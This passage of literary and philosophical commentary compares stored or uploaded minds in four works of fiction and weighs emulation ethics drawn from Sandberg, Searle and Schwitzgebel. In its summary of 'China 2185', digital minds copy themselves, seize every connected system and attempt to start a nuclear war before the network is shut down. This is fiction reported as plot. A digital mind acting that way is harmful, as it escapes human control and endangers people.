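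The philosopher Anders Sandberg argued for extending such protection to uploads in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as the brain did. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious, so Sandberg proposes that we assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the care that a laboratory owes a real mouse, including pain relief, and an emulated human would get the consideration we owe a human being. He reasons that treating a mere imitation too well is a smaller mistake than abusing something that can suffer.

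Sandberg also points out that anybody with access to an emulation's hardware could erase, alter or copy it, perhaps without its noticing, so its personal safety would depend on computer security. The mind Wang Jun carries is an extreme case, because a beggar can keep it in a torn pocket and a stronger boy could take it from him as easily as the red chair.

Some philosophers would reject the starting point. John Searle argued that a simulation of a mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated storm isn't wet. If he was right, the cube is a good after all, and the parties are quarrelling over a valuable recording. But Sandberg's rule is meant for people who can't be sure that Searle was right, and the holder of the cube is certainly one of them. Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (2023), which is not a direct reply to Sandberg, raises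 a more practical worry. It argues that giving full rights to things that lack an inner life can also be a grave mistake, since it could mean sacrificing real human interests for nothing. With millions of doubtful minds, the sacrifice could be enormous. With one cube it is small, because some powerful people would lose a bargaining chip and a poor boy, the only one whose loss deserves much sympathy, would lose a sale.

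Sandberg's rule is harder to apply to Wang Jun's choice. If we should treat the recorded mind as we would treat the man, then smashing the cube looks like killing him, even if the boy means it kindly. A believer in rebirth can answer that death is not the end for this prisoner and that an endless void is worse. But most believers do not think rebirth entitles them to kill their neighbours, and the same belief would excuse the murder of any lama. The best justification for breaking the cube would be the prisoner's own request. People outside can apparently contact the mind, so somebody could ask it.

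Unlike the four factions, Bacigalupi recognises that the mind has something at stake. But he leaves the decision to the boy, so the mind remains a prisoner even if the boy is kind. The law might not help the mind either. Courts in many countries once enforced the sale of people whom everybody knew to be conscious, so proof that the cube holds a suffering man would not by itself stop anybody from trading it.

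## Three other stored minds in fiction

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a recorded mind asks for its own destruction. The mind is that of McCoy Pauley, a hacker from the outskirts of Atlanta who got the name Dixie Flatline by surviving brain death. The entertainment company Sense/Net recorded him before he died of heart trouble. The recording, which the characters call a construct, is a read-only cassette that reproduces his skills, obsessions and reflexes. Case, a younger hacker whom Pauley taught, can't imagine him agreeing to be recorded. Molly, the hired fighter who works with Case, is sure the company paid him a great deal.

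Case and Molly steal the construct for an employer who needs an expert for a later break-in. Case spends nine days getting through Sense/Net's electronic defences. A gang then starts a panic in the building by falsely reporting a dangerous drug in the ventilation. Fourteen people die, and Molly limps out on a broken leg with a black storage unit that looks like a rifle magazine. The same vault holds the company's new autumn programmes, which would have made the thieves rich, and Molly finds it weird that they have to leave those behind and take only the dead man.

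At first the Flatline remembers nothing from one session to the next. Case disconnects him in the middle of a conversation, plugs him back in, and has to introduce himself again. Case then links the cassette to a computer's memory bank so that the Flatline can keep a running memory. When Case puts him to work, the Flatline asks whether he has any choice.

After enough time with a memory, he works out that he is dead. He tells Case it bothers him that nothing bothers him. He remembers a fellow prisoner in Siberia who lost a thumb to frostbite and lay awake because the missing thumb itched. Then he asks Case to erase him when the job is over. *Immortal ROMs* (Coane 2006), a set of notes for an undergraduate course at Brown University, asks whether the thumb stands for the reason he wants to be destroyed. It probably does, since he has lost his feelings but can still tell that they are missing.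 When Case asks him outright if he is sentient, he answers that it feels as though he is, but he is "really just a bunch of ROM".

Agents of the Turing Registry, the police who keep artificial intelligences in check, later arrest Case and tell him they will erase the construct with a pulse weapon. He objects that Sense/Net will be angry. One of them answers that the company is in trouble already "for having owned such a thing". She doesn't explain the offence, but it is unlikely to be one against Pauley, since the Registry exists to stop machines from becoming too clever. Erasing the construct would have granted Pauley's wish, but the police die before they can do it. Near the end an artificial intelligence tells Case that Pauley "has his wish" and more. On the last page Case hears a laugh like the Flatline's close by, which leaves some doubt about whether he has gone.

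### The dead men of *China 2185*

Liu Cixin was a computer engineer at a power plant in Shanxi when he wrote *China 2185* in 1989. No publisher has officially issued the novel, but copies have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. Imbach (2024) devotes most of a chapter in *Digital China* to it.

In the novel's China, medicine has made people nearly immortal. Seven generations of a family live under one roof, and the old heavily outnumber the young. A new scanning technique turns the brains of six dead men, including Mao Zedong, into independent software. The authorities first keep the six on a secure network, then let them onto the country's general network after they demand recognition as full citizens.

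The danger comes from another of the six, known as Brain 2, who copies himself into a vast number of digital people. They set up a state, the Republic of Huaxia, to restore traditional Chinese culture. They hunt down any copy that deviates from the norm, take over every connected system and try to start a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. China's leader, a 29-year-old woman, shuts down the network. The copies think about 2.6 million times as fast as humans, so their last two hours amount to six hundred years, which they spend trying to prove their ethical system mathematically.

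Imbach stresses that Mao is only a minor character. In her reading, a technology that could fix the past in place for good is more of a threat than his return. She connects this fear with the Chinese debates of the late 1980s, when the influential scholars Jin Guantao and Liu Qingfeng argued that Confucianism had kept Chinese society in an "ultrastable structure". Near the end, the digital Mao reflects that without death there is no life. A Tibetan Buddhist might agree, though for different reasons. The dead who stay on the network hold back the young, much as the lama in the datacube holds back his successor.

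### "Lena"

The British writer who publishes as qntm wrote "Lena" (2021) as an encyclopedia article from the future. It describes a 2031 scan of the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology researcher. The scan was the first human upload that a computer could run. Acevedo agreed to the early copies, but other people later shared the scan without asking him, and he tried to stop them. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Lena*, the courts ruled that "the biological original did not have a legal right to restrict its use". After that, anyone could copy the scan and put the copies to work.

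The scan is cooperative, though not especially talented. Most people's uploads panic when started. Acevedo volunteered and was excited about the research, so his upload wakes up cheerful, and users get the best results by telling it that the year is 2033. It then believes it is helping with early experiments, when it is doing routine work decades later. Together, the copies have lived more than 150 billion years. The living Acevedo came to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted.

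qntm's "Lena" is named after Lena Forsén, a *Playboy* model whose photograph engineers used for decades to test image-processing software, without her consent and later against her wishes. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, readers responded to qntm's follow-up essay, "'Lena' isn't about uploading". They mostly took the story to be about how technology lets people treat present-day workers as less than human. One reader thought of Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient whose cells doctors took without her knowledge in 1951 and laboratories have grown ever since. Another objected that some good science fiction does speculate about problems that may arise in the future. "Lena" supports both readings, because its account of how people would exploit an upload depends on how they already treat one another.

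### The same questions for all four

| | "Pocketful of Dharma" | *Neuromancer* | *China 2185* | "Lena" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the medium? | Whoever has the cube | A company, then thieves | The state, until the minds get onto the open network | Anyone with a copy |
| Can the mind be copied? | Apparently not | Nobody tries | Yes, and one mind copies itself | Yes, without limit |
| Does it speak, and what does it want? | Apparently yes; release or company | Yes; to be erased | Yes; citizenship, then the return of the old China | Yes; to help, until it learns how people use it |
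| Does anyone treat it as a person? | Wang Jun, up to a point | Case, most of the time | The authorities, up to a point | Almost nobody |
| What gives it value? | A religious office with political power | Skill at breaking into computers | Mao's name, though it hardly matters | Cheap labour |

Whether the stored mind can be copied affects the plots most. Bacigalupi's plot depends on there being only one cube. Gibson's heist also depends on a physical object, because nobody can read the material in the vault without first taking it out. Sense/Net discovers the theft by checking its inventory, and no character mentions a backup.

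Anyone can use the scan in "Lena" without stealing it, so the story has no heist or chase, but Acevedo's copies are at the mercy of whoever runs them. The court decisions on ownership made his position worse, because he lost control of the scan and the copies gained no rights. A ruling that nobody owned the Dalai Lama's mind could have the same result if it left everybody free to use the cube.

The power to copy a mind is most dangerous when the mind itself has it. Brain 2 doesn't need fame or followers, because he can produce a whole nation of people who agree or nearly agree with him. The lama in the cube can't copy himself, and even if he persuaded Wang Jun to help him, his only ally would be a small boy with no money.

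What these minds want depends a good deal on what they can remember. The Flatline asks for erasure only after Case has given him a working memory. Case needed a colleague who could remember their conversations during a long job, but the memory also gave the Flatline time to understand what had happened to him. In "Lena" the users can keep a copy from reaching that understanding by starting again from the original scan, which remembers nothing of its earlier work. A fresh copy's good mood therefore shows only how Acevedo felt in 2031. It is no more evidence of consent than the Flatline's willingness to chat would have been before Case connected the memory bank.

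If the lama has been awake in the void for years, as TV Tropes says, he has had plenty of time to learn what captivity is like. A request from him to be let out would therefore carry more weight than the Flatline's first words or a new Acevedo's cheerfulness. It would still be hard to know whether years of isolation had damaged his judgement.

Consent at the time of recording doesn't settle much either. Acevedo volunteered, and Pauley may have sold himself for a large sum, but the later version of each man wants the recording deleted. Mao had been dead for two centuries, so nobody could have asked him. Reviewers of "Pocketful of Dharma" don't explain how anyone came to record the Dalai Lama. Even a signed contract would be a weak argument for keeping him in the cube, because the living man couldn't have known what years inside it would be like.

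In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the artificial intelligence behind the break-in has limited Swiss citizenship, but a family corporation owns its computer and basic software. The Flatline finds this funny and compares it to somebody owning Case's brain while "your thoughts have Swiss citizenship". He is worse off, since he is company property and has no citizenship at all. In *China 2185*, the dead men demand citizenship early on. Their later conduct gives the government good reason to regret letting them onto the network, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to ask for citizenship.

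### What Bacigalupi took from Gibson

*Neuromancer* is the only likely source for "Pocketful of Dharma" among the three comparisons. Bacigalupi wrote the story after asking Gibson's advice. The Westword profile doesn't name the Flatline as a model, but he probably was one, because the resemblance is close. In both plots, people low down in a criminal scheme carry a famous dead man, stored on portable hardware, for employers they don't know.

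*China 2185* is a parallel to Bacigalupi's story. Bacigalupi could read Chinese, but there is no sign that he came across Liu Cixin's unpublished manuscript from Shanxi. Liu probably didn't get the idea from Gibson either. Imbach notes that Liu wrote the novel well before American cyberpunk appeared in Chinese, and that the first Chinese edition of *Neuromancer* came out only in 1999, the year of Bacigalupi's debut. "Lena" came out more than two decades after Bacigalupi's story.

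A minor episode in *Neuromancer* is in some ways closer to Wang Jun's situation than the theft of the Flatline. A dealer in stolen software tells Case about Jimmy, a burglar who stole a jewelled mechanical head from a rich family's home in orbit and took it to an art dealer. The head turned out to be a talking computer terminal. The family sent a polite assassin, who paid the art dealer for the head and asked who had brought it in. Within days Jimmy was dead. Wang Jun runs a similar risk whenever he looks for a buyer, because the person who most wants the cube may find him before he knows who that person is.

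Bacigalupi gives the recording to someone who has less use for it than Case does. Case is broke and in trouble when his employer finds him, but he is a trained hacker with expensive equipment. He knows how a recorded personality works, he knew Pauley, and he has a job that needs Pauley's talents. Wang Jun has no computer to break into and no political cause that a lama could help. He can sell, hide, keep or smash the cube, so he has to think about what should happen to the mind, and he isn't distracted by needing its help. Case likes the Flatline but needs him to finish the job, so he has a strong reason to put off the Flatline's request to be erased.

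The change of setting also matters. Imbach uses the term "techno-orientalism" for the way cyberpunk presents East Asian societies as exotic. There is some of this in *Neuromancer*, where Case is an American adrift among the neon signs and illegal clinics of Chiba, in Japan. Bacigalupi still includes triads and a gangster in an arcade, but the foreigners in his story, some businessmen and a corpse, are minor characters, and the main character is a poor Chinese boy.

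Bacigalupi's other large change is to make the mind valuable for the office it holds. Pauley is valued for his skill, and even if he was the best, other hackers are available. Molly points out that their employer could have hired twenty first-rate hackers for what he gave up to get Case back to work. Nobody can hire a substitute Dalai Lama. Fame alone wouldn't make a mind this valuable, as Mao's small part in *China 2185* suggests. Mao's position passed to other people when he died, and his scanned brain has no claim to it. A Dalai Lama's office passes by rebirth, so a recording that prevents the rebirth also prevents the succession.

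A skill is also much easier to check than an identity. The Flatline proves his worth in one evening by helping Case get into a database in London. A buyer of the datacube could question the lama for weeks and still need Tibetans to accept that he was the right man. The monks' usual test with the dead man's belongings wouldn't help, because a recording with all his memories would pass it whether or not it contained his consciousness. The Chinese government might pay to keep the cube out of Tibetan hands without being sure it held the real lama, but the rebels would need more certainty because they would be asking people to follow the recording.

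Destroying the recording also means something different in each story. The Flatline expects nothing after erasure and wants it for that reason. If Wang Jun accepts the Tibetan view, destroying the recording would let the Dalai Lama be reborn as a child, and a search party and at least one government would each try to find him first.
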